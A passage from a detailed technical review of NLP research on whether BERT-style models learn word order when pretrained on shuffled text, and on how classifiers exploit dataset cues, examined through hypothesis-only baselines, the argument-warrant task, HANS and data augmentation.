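| QQP | 98% | 89% |
| QNLI | 89% | 75% |
| PAWS | 87% | 55% |
| MRPC | 84% | 48% |
| MNLI | 83% | 58% |
| RTE | 75% | 15% |
| SST-2 | 72% | 35% |

A network pretrained only on shuffled sentences keeps between about 70% and nearly all of the benefit of pretraining. Most of that retained benefit depends on information about which words occur in the same sentence, since mixing sentences together reduces it far more on RTE, SST-2, MRPC and PAWS. SST-2 keeps the smallest share of the benefit in the first column, which agrees with Hessel and Schofield's result for that task.

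The shares are probably somewhat too high because the baseline is weak. The team fine-tuned the networks with random weights at learning rates that suit pretrained ones. A better baseline would reduce the gains from both kinds of pretraining by the same number of points, which would lower the shares. If the baseline is instead the average of GloVe vectors, which scored 72.1 on QNLI, the share on QNLI falls from 89% to 83%.

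Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with language. Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, fine-tuned BERT on tasks such as recognising palindromes and finding the median of a list of numbers. Networks pretrained only on shuffled or alphabetically sorted sentences still clearly beat networks with random weights. On average over six such tasks, BERT did about 2% worse when its pretraining sentences were shuffled and 3% worse when they were sorted. Almost any kind of pretraining seems to make it easier for a network to learn new tasks, much as Wu and colleagues found with their coded English.

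The Facebook team's published loss figures understate the damage from removing word order. The appendix defines loss as the drop in accuracy divided by the gap between chance and the accuracy of the model pretrained on normal text. But the published values match the drop divided by that model's full accuracy. For RTE, the published loss is 7%, while the appendix formula gives 22%.

The CoLA scores are too noisy to support a firm ranking. The control copies averaged 52.5 with a standard deviation of 21, which suggests that some fine-tuning runs failed completely, and the copies trained on runs of four words varied even more. When the team repeated the single-word condition with different random seeds for the shuffling, the CoLA score rose from 31 to 50, about level with the control. This noise matters because a grammar task is where one would most expect scrambled pretraining to hurt. The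 CoLA scores in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* are also hard to interpret, because even its normally trained BERT did badly.

### Where the classifiers learned word order

The models pretrained on shuffled text must use word order to some extent, because they could not otherwise have scored 89.7% on PAWS. They may have learned it during fine-tuning, where the sentences were in their normal order. The team tested this by shuffling the fine-tuning sentences, the test sentences or both. Together, the results give the accuracy when word order is available in neither pretraining nor the task's own sentences, only in the task's sentences, or in both.

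| Task | Order nowhere | Order in the task's sentences only | Order in pretraining too |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 63.2 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| RTE | 64.9 | 68.5 | 73.6 |
| SST-2 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| MRPC | 82.7 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| MNLI | 79.8 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| QNLI | 88.2 | 89.1 | 92.5 |

PAWS stands apart. Word order is worth 31 points there, and the classifiers learned 26 of those points from the labelled pairs alone. (Some of this may be a cue that PAWS contains by accident, since the team cites evidence that the distance between the swapped words helps to predict the label.)

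On the other five tasks, word order adds only four to nine points in total, and pretraining on normally ordered text accounts for 45% to 80% of that gain. Models pretrained on scrambled text do well on GLUE largely because GLUE scores depend so little on word order.

The team also fine-tuned on shuffled sentences and tested on normal ones. Accuracy barely changed on QQP and QNLI but fell sharply on CoLA, RTE and PAWS. In this test, the models pretrained on scrambled text did better than the control on RTE (65.7% against 57.9%), MRPC and CoLA. The team's explanation is that a model pretrained on normal text represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind doesn't carry over to the other.

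The same mismatch makes models pretrained on normal English lose more than models pretrained on scrambled text when only the test sentences are out of order. On MNLI, the models with normal pretraining lost 18 points, while those with scrambled pretraining lost 6.

Natural pretraining also helps a network learn a task quickly, an advantage that final accuracy does not show. The team measured how many bits it takes to transmit a task's labels using each network's predictions, as the network trained on growing blocks of 64 to 10,000 labelled examples. The faster a network learns the task, the fewer bits the later labels need. The control copies always needed the fewest bits, by a wide margin on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS, their advantage was largest at the start and faded as the other copies caught up. Pretraining without word order would therefore look considerably worse with few labelled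 examples than it does in the GLUE scores.

### Trained probes and agreement tests

Accuracy on GLUE indirectly measures what a network has learned about grammar, so the team also used probes. For one kind, the researcher freezes the network, runs sentences through it and trains a small classifier on the vectors it produces.

The main probe of this kind recovered dependency trees, in which every word except one links to the word it depends on. In "the dog bit the man", both nouns link to "bit". The score is the share of words the probe links correctly. The table gives results on a treebank of English web text.

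| Pretraining | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | Full parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 66.3 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 65.6 | 78.0 | 90.9 |
| Single words shuffled | 56.2 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Random words | 65.7 | 74.2 | 90.5 |

The shuffled copies score about ten points lower with the two smaller probes, but the bottom row undermines the comparison. The network in that row has never seen a sentence, so it cannot have learned how sentences are built. It still nearly matches the control on the linear probe, though the spread across runs was over seven points. Much of the score must therefore come from the probe, which trains on 12,543 parsed sentences and can learn which kinds of words are usually linked. With a full parser, which includes its own LSTM layers, the difference disappears.

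Ten further probes gave similar results. They test whether a model's representations encode facts such as a sentence's length, the tense of its verb or the depth of its syntax tree. The control copies scored highest on only three. The clearest gap was in detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, where the control copies scored 81.8%, the shuffled copies 58.4% and the copies trained on random words 57.4%.

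The other kind of probe involves no training. The team hid a verb and checked whether the network gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, for example "are" over "is" in "The letters from the bank are late". A bag-of-words model cannot do this reliably, because the sentence contains one singular and one plural noun, and only the order shows which is the subject. On sentences of this sort from Wikipedia, with singular and plural verbs in equal numbers, the control copies chose correctly 91.2% of the time. The copies trained on shuffled text scored 59.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Copies trained on text that kept runs of four words together scored only 66.9%.

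On a second set, of constructed sentence pairs, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. A third set replaces words with random ones of the same grammatical type, so the sentences make no sense. On this set the control and the shuffled copies both scored about 68%, but the tie means little because the control did badly and its runs varied by almost 12 points.

The agreement tests are the better evidence here, since a high score can only come from pretraining. Their results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining on shuffled text loses little. A network that cannot reliably pick "are" over "is" is missing something basic about English, and its GLUE scores hardly reflect this.

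Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, retested the shuffled RoBERTa that the Facebook team had released. Their probe is stricter than the 2021 ones. It can only use a linear map to place each word at a point in a 64-dimensional space, and it then connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines. If the vectors encode syntax, these lines should match the dependency tree. The probe recovered 81.5% of the tree's links for BERT-base, 76.2% for ModernBERT, and 9.3% for the shuffled RoBERTa at its best layer.

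That is about what a random tree would score. A tree over n words has n − 1 links out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10% for a twenty-word sentence. The 2021 linear probe found 57% of the links with the same kind of network on the same newspaper corpus. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the earlier probe learned most of the syntax itself instead of extracting it from the network.

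The new figure is also suspiciously low. A program that linked each word to its neighbour would do much better, because many English dependencies join neighbouring words, and there is reason to think the shuffled RoBERTa keeps some information about neighbours. Vigneaux and colleagues compared it with BERT and other models but not with the control copy from the original experiment, though the gap is too big for that omission to explain.

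### What the shuffling left in

Ravishankar and colleagues started from an odd result. Models pretrained on shuffled text did far better than models that read natural text without position embeddings. If the shuffled order is random, knowing a word's position should not help.

Part of the answer is that the Facebook team shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. RoBERTa splits less common words, so "scholar" might become "scho" and "lar", and these pieces always stayed next to each other in the right order. A network trained on this text can learn that "lar" usually follows "scho". To use that pattern, it needs to know which token comes next, so it learns position embeddings that encode which positions are adjacent.

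Short sentences also keep some information about the original word order after shuffling. When n words are shuffled at random, two neighbouring words stay together in the same order with a probability of about 1/n, or one in five for a five-word sentence. Over a large corpus, words that belong together therefore still appear side by side more often than others.

To see which of these traces mattered, Ravishankar and colleagues trained very small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences from books and looked at how similar the embeddings of different positions became. When they shuffled the words before splitting them into subword pieces, nearby positions developed a regular pattern of similarity, like the one in the full-size models. When they shuffled the pieces after splitting, the pattern was weaker but still present.

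They traced the remainder to sentence length. Some words, such as "thank" (because of "thank you"), are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so where a sentence ends gives a little information about its words. To check this, they drew words at random from the whole corpus, which produced no pattern. They then drew words from two separate lists, one for short sentences and one for long, and a pattern appeared again, although this text also had no word order.

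They also tested the full-size models by feeding intact sentences to the frozen networks and training a simple classifier to predict, from the vectors of two words, which word came first. With 10,000 training pairs, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the control, 71.8% for the shuffled copy and 50.2% for the copy without position embeddings. A regression that predicted a word's position from its vector explained 68%, 60% and 3% of the variance for the same three models, in that order.

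Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that the shuffled models retain information about natural word order, but the probes show only that the models keep track of word positions. Any network with position embeddings receives each word's position as part of its input, so it is not very surprising that a classifier can recover it. The study lacks a useful control, a network with position embeddings and random weights. The agreement tests suggest, though, that the shuffled models have not learned what word order means in English.

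The shuffled copies do seem to have working position embeddings, which are hard to learn later. Ravishankar and colleagues took the copy that had pretrained without position embeddings and added them just before fine-tuning it. This helped on only one of five GLUE tasks, MNLI, and adding random noise to the network gave a similar small gain there. Clouâtre and colleagues' transformer without pretraining also never learned to use position from a single task's examples. Pretraining, even on scrambled text, had probably already taught the shuffled copies to use position, which would explain how they could learn word order from the PAWS pairs.

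*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about splitting. The researchers trained small left-to-right models from scratch on European Parliament speeches in ten languages. They then measured surprisal, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the next token, on new text with the same kind of scrambling. Irregular order raised surprisal in every language, and shuffling word pieces raised it more than shuffling whole words. The extra surprisal was largest in languages such as Finnish and Czech, which tend to have more pieces per word. Whole-word shuffling therefore leaves a model a good deal to learn from, though less in English than in Finnish. These models predict the next word and were not tested on classification, and the researchers suspect that models that fill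 in blanks are less sensitive to order.

The Facebook team had already checked for another possible leak. Its program used the same random seed for every sentence, so all sentences of a given length were rearranged in the same way, and a network could in principle learn to undo it. The team repeated the pretraining with varying seeds and got nearly the same scores, apart from CoLA and a gain of two points on PAWS. It is unclear how often the seed changed. According to the text, it changed for every sentence, but according to the caption of the results, it changed for each fifth of the corpus, which would still leave only five rearrangements per sentence length.

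In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much a fixed shuffling rule might help. They trained language models on English shuffled either by a fixed rule or afresh for every sentence, and compared perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

| Model | Perplexity increase, fixed rule | Perplexity increase, new order each time |
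|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (about 115 million parameters) | 58% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 39% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 37% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 17% | 39% |

Larger models are much better at learning text scrambled by a fixed rule, but no better at learning text shuffled afresh. Some of the difficulty of fresh shuffling is unavoidable, because a twenty-word sentence can be arranged in about 2 × 10¹⁸ orders and no model can predict which one will appear. A fixed rule helps least in models the size of GPT-2, and RoBERTa-base is about that size, so the shared seed probably made little difference in 2021. Repeating the experiment with a much larger network would require shuffling each sentence afresh. The Llama and Qwen models had been trained on enormous amounts of normal English before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on scrambled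 text, so their results don't show what a large network would learn from scrambled text alone.

### Tasks outside GLUE

In the most important part of their reply, Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the Facebook team's models on new tasks. Seven came from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and the other was WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. The figures are accuracy, or F1 where marked.

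| Task | Decision | Natural text | Single words shuffled | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (F1) | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news story? | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Winograd schemas | Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| CommitmentBank (F1) | Does the writer hold an embedded claim to be true? | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what does the gap refer to? | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
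| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage? | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Words in Context | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible? | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC (F1) | Which answers does the passage support? | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by 8.1 points on average on the first six tasks, but by 1.75 on COPA and MultiRC. Ravishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to how much an answer depends on context. In one of their Winograd examples, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", both men are equally plausible as the one who fails to convince. To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know that Sid did the explaining, which only the word order shows. On these puzzles, the shuffled copy loses all the benefit of pretraining. It does no better than a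 copy without position embeddings, or than one pretrained on randomly drawn words (65.1%).

WinoGrande and ReCoRD also filtered out examples that a program could solve from word associations. The large losses on both tasks support the idea that GLUE scores hold up because GLUE still contains such examples.

The two groups of tasks differ less clearly than the averages suggest. The loss on MultiRC is small only in F1 score. On the stricter measure, which requires getting every answer to a question right, the score fell by almost a third, from 21.9% for the control to 15.0% for the shuffled copy. COPA has two options, so the control's 61.6% is only 11.6 points above guessing, which left little room for a drop. The figures are averages of three runs, and the Winograd and CommitmentBank sets are small, so the exact size of any single gap is uncertain, but the shuffled copy scored lower on all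 eight tasks.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Facebook team bases its claim that pretraining works mostly through word co-occurrence on GLUE and PAWS scores. Ravishankar and colleagues accept those scores, and the claim largely stands for those benchmarks. It is weaker as a claim about what a network learns, because the shuffled text still carried some information about order. Ravishankar and colleagues' case that order matters rests mainly on SuperGLUE and WinoGrande results, which come from full-size models and are hard to explain away. Their account of how order information survived the shuffling rests on patterns in the position embeddings of tiny models that were not meant to be fine-tuned. Neither side ran the experiment that would settle how much this remaining information matters, which is to pretrain a full-size RoBERTa on text whose word pieces, and not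 just its words, are out of order, and then fine-tune it on the same tasks.

### What a network misses without word order

Two recent studies look specifically at the loss of verb meaning. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, trained small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. They shuffled one version of the text with the Facebook team's program. In another, they kept the word order but replaced the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around each verb with random ones, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". The shuffled text preserves which words appear near each verb but loses the grammar, while the replaced text does the opposite.

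They then tested whether the models could pick the right verb in ordinary sentences. Both changes lowered accuracy, and shuffling lowered it more. Shuffling had a larger effect on verbs of thinking and perceiving, such as "want" and "know", than on physical verbs such as "push". In GPT-2, accuracy fell by 9 points for the first group and 5 for the second. That makes sense, because the meaning of a verb like "think" shows up less in the nouns around it than in the kind of clause that can follow it.

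The model trained on shuffled text had never seen normal word order, which the test sentences used, but this doesn't fully explain its low score on verbs. Unfamiliar order alone would have hurt nouns and verbs alike. When the researchers ran the same comparison on nouns, the ranking reversed, and replacing the surrounding words did more harm than shuffling them. A network trained on shuffled text seems to learn fairly well what things are, but less well what they do to each other. This may be why performance after scrambled pretraining holds up on film reviews and question matching but not on pronoun puzzles.

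Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, repeated the verb test with GPT-2 models trained on four kinds of English: speech to children, conversation between adults, the written part of the British National Corpus, and Wikipedia. Shuffling impaired verb learning in all four, and significantly more in the models trained on written text than in those trained on speech.

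Sentence length may explain a good part of that difference. In their data, sentences addressed to children average 4.6 words, and sentences in the two written sources average about 20. By the 1/n rule, shuffling leaves roughly a fifth of neighbouring pairs together in the sentences addressed to children and a twentieth in the written ones. Sentences in the books and encyclopaedia articles that the Facebook team shuffled for RoBERTa are closer in length to those in the written sources.

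## Test sets where the surface cue gives the wrong answer

Models pretrained on scrambled text keep most of their GLUE scores because GLUE seldom penalises a classifier for ignoring word order. One reason is that researchers usually split a single pool of examples into training and test sets, so a cue that predicts the label in one set predicts it about as well in the other. A classifier can then score well by using the cue, without working out what the sentence means. To find out whether it does, researchers write test examples in which the cue points to the wrong label.

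### How cues get into the data

For each premise in SNLI and MNLI, a crowd worker wrote one hypothesis that had to be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that could not be true (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers developed habits in how they wrote each kind. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis is vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one adds a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction adds a "not".

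To measure how much these habits reveal, they trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, whereas always giving the most common label would score about 35% on either.

They ranked the cue words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

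PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

"Sleeping" ranks high for contradiction in SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, because a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes. Some cues may come from the instructions. Their sample entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among SNLI's five strongest signs of entailment. But none of the top words appears in more than about 8% of the hypotheses with its label, so fastText must combine many weak cues.

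Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using InferSent. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The relative gains were largest on SNLI (69.0% accuracy) and MNLI (55.5%), the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the task. In SNLI, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions.

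A high hypothesis-only score doesn't always mean the data is bad, though. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in events, InferSent scored 86.6% without the premises, higher than the best published result with them (80.6%). Many of the dataset's hypotheses resemble "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label without a premise.

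The existence of a cue also doesn't show how much a classifier that sees both sentences depends on it. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three networks they trained on full pairs scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They correctly attribute most of the networks' success to the easy examples, but on SNLI those examples supply about 72% of this network's correct answers, only slightly more than their 67% share of the test set. A network that used only the hypothesis would probably do very badly on the hard examples, so this one must have got a good deal from the premises.

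Pretrained models face the same cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained transformer, scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. On three newer Hebrew inference sets in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 41% and 58%, compared with 33% for guessing.

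### Choosing the missing step of an argument

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task on which BERT did suspiciously well. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links the reason to the claim, and the system has to pick the right one. The wrong warrant, combined with the same reason, supports the opposite claim. The table paraphrases one item, and its right-hand column shows how Niven and Kao later altered it.

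| Part | Original item | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Users are free to avoid Google | The same |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not send users to Google | Every rival search engine sends users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends users to Google | Rival search engines do not send users to Google |

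Answering takes some knowledge of search engines, consumer choice and monopolies, and the dataset has only 1,210 training items. Yet the best of 20 BERT-large runs scored 77.0%, against 79.8% for people without training in the task and 90.9% for people with it. (The median run scored 71.2%, and five of the 20 barely learned anything.)

BERT gives each warrant its own score, after reading it together with the claim and the reason. A single word in a warrant can therefore raise that warrant's score directly. Niven and Kao measured how useful a word k would be as a cue with three quantities:

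- applicability α(k) = number of items in which k appears in one warrant but not the other
- productivity π(k) = share of those items in which the warrant containing k is right
- coverage ξ(k) = α(k) / number of items

With two warrants to choose from, a cue helps if its productivity, the share of cases where it points to the right warrant when it applies, is above 50%. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% over the whole dataset, meaning that it applied in 64% of cases. In the training portion, its productivity was 65% and its coverage 66%, so a program that chose the warrant with "not" when the cue applied, and guessed otherwise, would get 0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5, or about 60%, right.

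In the test portion, however, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, and the same program would score about 51%, so "not" alone can't explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao say it is one cue among many, and that BERT relied on it less than two simpler networks did.

Better evidence comes from BERT's scores when they removed parts of the argument and trained it again:

| Input | Mean of 20 runs | Median | Best run |
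|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Niven and Kao explain the 77% as a sum in which warrants alone give 71%, the reason adds four points and the claim adds two. That sum is shaky because it compares the best of 20 runs in each row, and on average adding only the reason or only the claim made BERT worse. The first two rows are enough to make the point. BERT's mean score fell by only 1.5 points when the claim and reason were both removed, even though that left no argument to complete.

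Niven and Kao then made a test set in which cues in the warrants could not help. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the right and wrong warrants swapped, as in the table's last column. Every word now appears equally often in right and wrong warrants. A system that looks only at the warrants must choose the same one in both versions, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. BERT averaged 50.4%, and its best run reached 53.3%. They report that all their models fell to chance, but give figures only for BERT.

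Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. For the classifiers they trained, this seems right, since a classifier that understood even some of the arguments should have changed its choice when the claim was reversed. But the 1,210 training items were full of cues, so the results don't show whether BERT could have learned more from better data. Training on negated items raised scores above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute this to cues in the combination of claim and warrant.

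### HANS and its three heuristics

Inference datasets contain another cue, the words that premise and hypothesis share. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailed.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described three rules of thumb that a classifier could learn from such data and built a test set, HANS, on which each rule fails half the time.

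| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Example where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its syntax tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

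Each rule is a special case of the one above it. All three work well on MNLI's training data, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a classifier could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

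HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 sentence templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where it gives the right label and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. Almost any noun in the vocabulary makes sense as the subject or object of the verbs, so a lawyer can visit a doctor or a doctor can visit a lawyer. This avoids the problem with Pham and colleagues' swapped nouns, where a charitable reader might mentally correct "the Phillips missions". HANS uses only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment" because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. Answering "entailment" every time scores 50%.

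McCoy and colleagues compared BERT-base with three networks that lacked its pretraining. DA compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order, ESIM is built on an LSTM, and SPINN combines words according to a parser's syntax tree. They trained all four on ordinary MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
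|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The three other networks average 50% or 51% over the six HANS columns, and BERT averages 55%. These networks answered "entailment" almost every time, so their scores near 50% are not the result of guessing.

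BERT did better than the others on two of the three non-entailed groups, so pretraining helped a little. In about half the pairs of one type, it recognised that a sentence like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't entail that the senators ran. But it got none right on the simplest type, where the subject and object swap places ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators").

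HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Three linguists scored 97%, but 95 crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 others who failed simple control questions. The workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their errors probably came from inattention, not from applying an overlap rule.

To see whether the networks could learn HANS, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the same 30 templates to the MNLI training data. BERT then got every group right, but so did ESIM, which has no pretraining, so the result is little evidence of understanding. They therefore repeated the training with different templates left out each time and tested the networks on those. On the left-out templates, BERT scored 100% for subject–object swaps but 0% for passive sentences.

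### One hundred copies of BERT

All these BERT figures come from a single fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Only the starting weights of the small classification layer and the order of the training examples differed between runs.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
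| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject–object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |

Any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI labels. But on examples with swapped subjects and objects, one run got everything wrong and another got two thirds right, so the 0% in the original HANS experiment was partly due to chance. The broader finding still holds, because even the best of 100 runs scored only 14% on the subsequence pairs and 24% on the constituent pairs.

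Because of this spread, MNLI accuracy is also not enough to tell which rule a given copy has learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work suggesting that the copies are of two distinct kinds. Those that handle the overlap pairs fairly well and those that fail on them sit in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of good solutions with worse ones in between. If so, small chance differences early in fine-tuning may determine which kind a developer gets.

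### Adding a few hundred examples

BERT's failures on HANS have two obvious explanations. Pretraining may not have given BERT the grammar that the pairs require, or BERT may have the grammar but training on MNLI did too little to make the model use it. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that extra training data would have different effects in the two cases. If BERT has the grammar, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others too; otherwise, it would need many examples of each.

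Their best method used a hypothesis from MNLI as a new premise, swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, and labelled the pair as not entailed. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to nearly 300,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set.

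| HANS pairs | No extra pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swaps, not entailed | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clauses, not entailed | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives, not entailed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All overlap pairs, not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| All overlap pairs, entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence pairs, not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
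| Constituent pairs, not entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| All of HANS | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The gain on relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", is the most informative because none of the extra pairs was designed to teach them. Adding shuffled sentences with random labels did not help. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly represented the grammar but had not connected it to the task, though it may represent passives poorly.

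The last row of the table calls for caution because the overall score rose by only five or six points. Part of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from the classifier answering "not entailed" more often, which lowered its score by 19 points on overlap pairs that were entailed. Some of the pattern might be explained by a cruder rule, that a hypothesis is doubtful when its words come in a different order from the premise's. Under that rule, the classifier would wrongly infer "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers", because the nouns keep their places, and it did get nearly all such pairs wrong.

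But the crude rule would also reject entailed passives, because their nouns change places too. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". The classifier still accepted 67% of these passives, down from 100%, so BERT probably learned both some grammar and a new cue from the extra pairs.

### Counterexamples already in the training data

Later pretrained models did better on HANS without extra pairs. To find out why, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned five versions of BERT and RoBERTa for up to 20 passes through the data, instead of the usual three or four. They used HANS as the hard test for models trained on MNLI, and PAWS pairs, whose two sentences share the same words, for models trained on the Quora question pairs of QQP.

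| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining, larger models, more pretraining text and longer fine-tuning all raised accuracy on HANS. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the fine-tuning data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who follow the standard practice of stopping when the ordinary test score levels off therefore stop too early for HANS.

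Tu and colleagues traced the gains to a small number of exceptions in MNLI. They counted 727 non-entailed training pairs, about 0.2% of the total, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues evidently used a stricter definition, since they counted 261. When Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that shared the most words, HANS scores fell for every model. After 6.4% of the data was removed, most pretrained models scored near chance, as low as the model trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random examples did not lower the scores.

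On this account, pretraining makes a classifier much better at learning from the few examples that break the overlap rule, without itself teaching the classifier that the rule is bad. But that 6.4% is many thousands of pairs, far more than the 727 clear exceptions, so the models must also have learned from pairs that share most but not all of their words.

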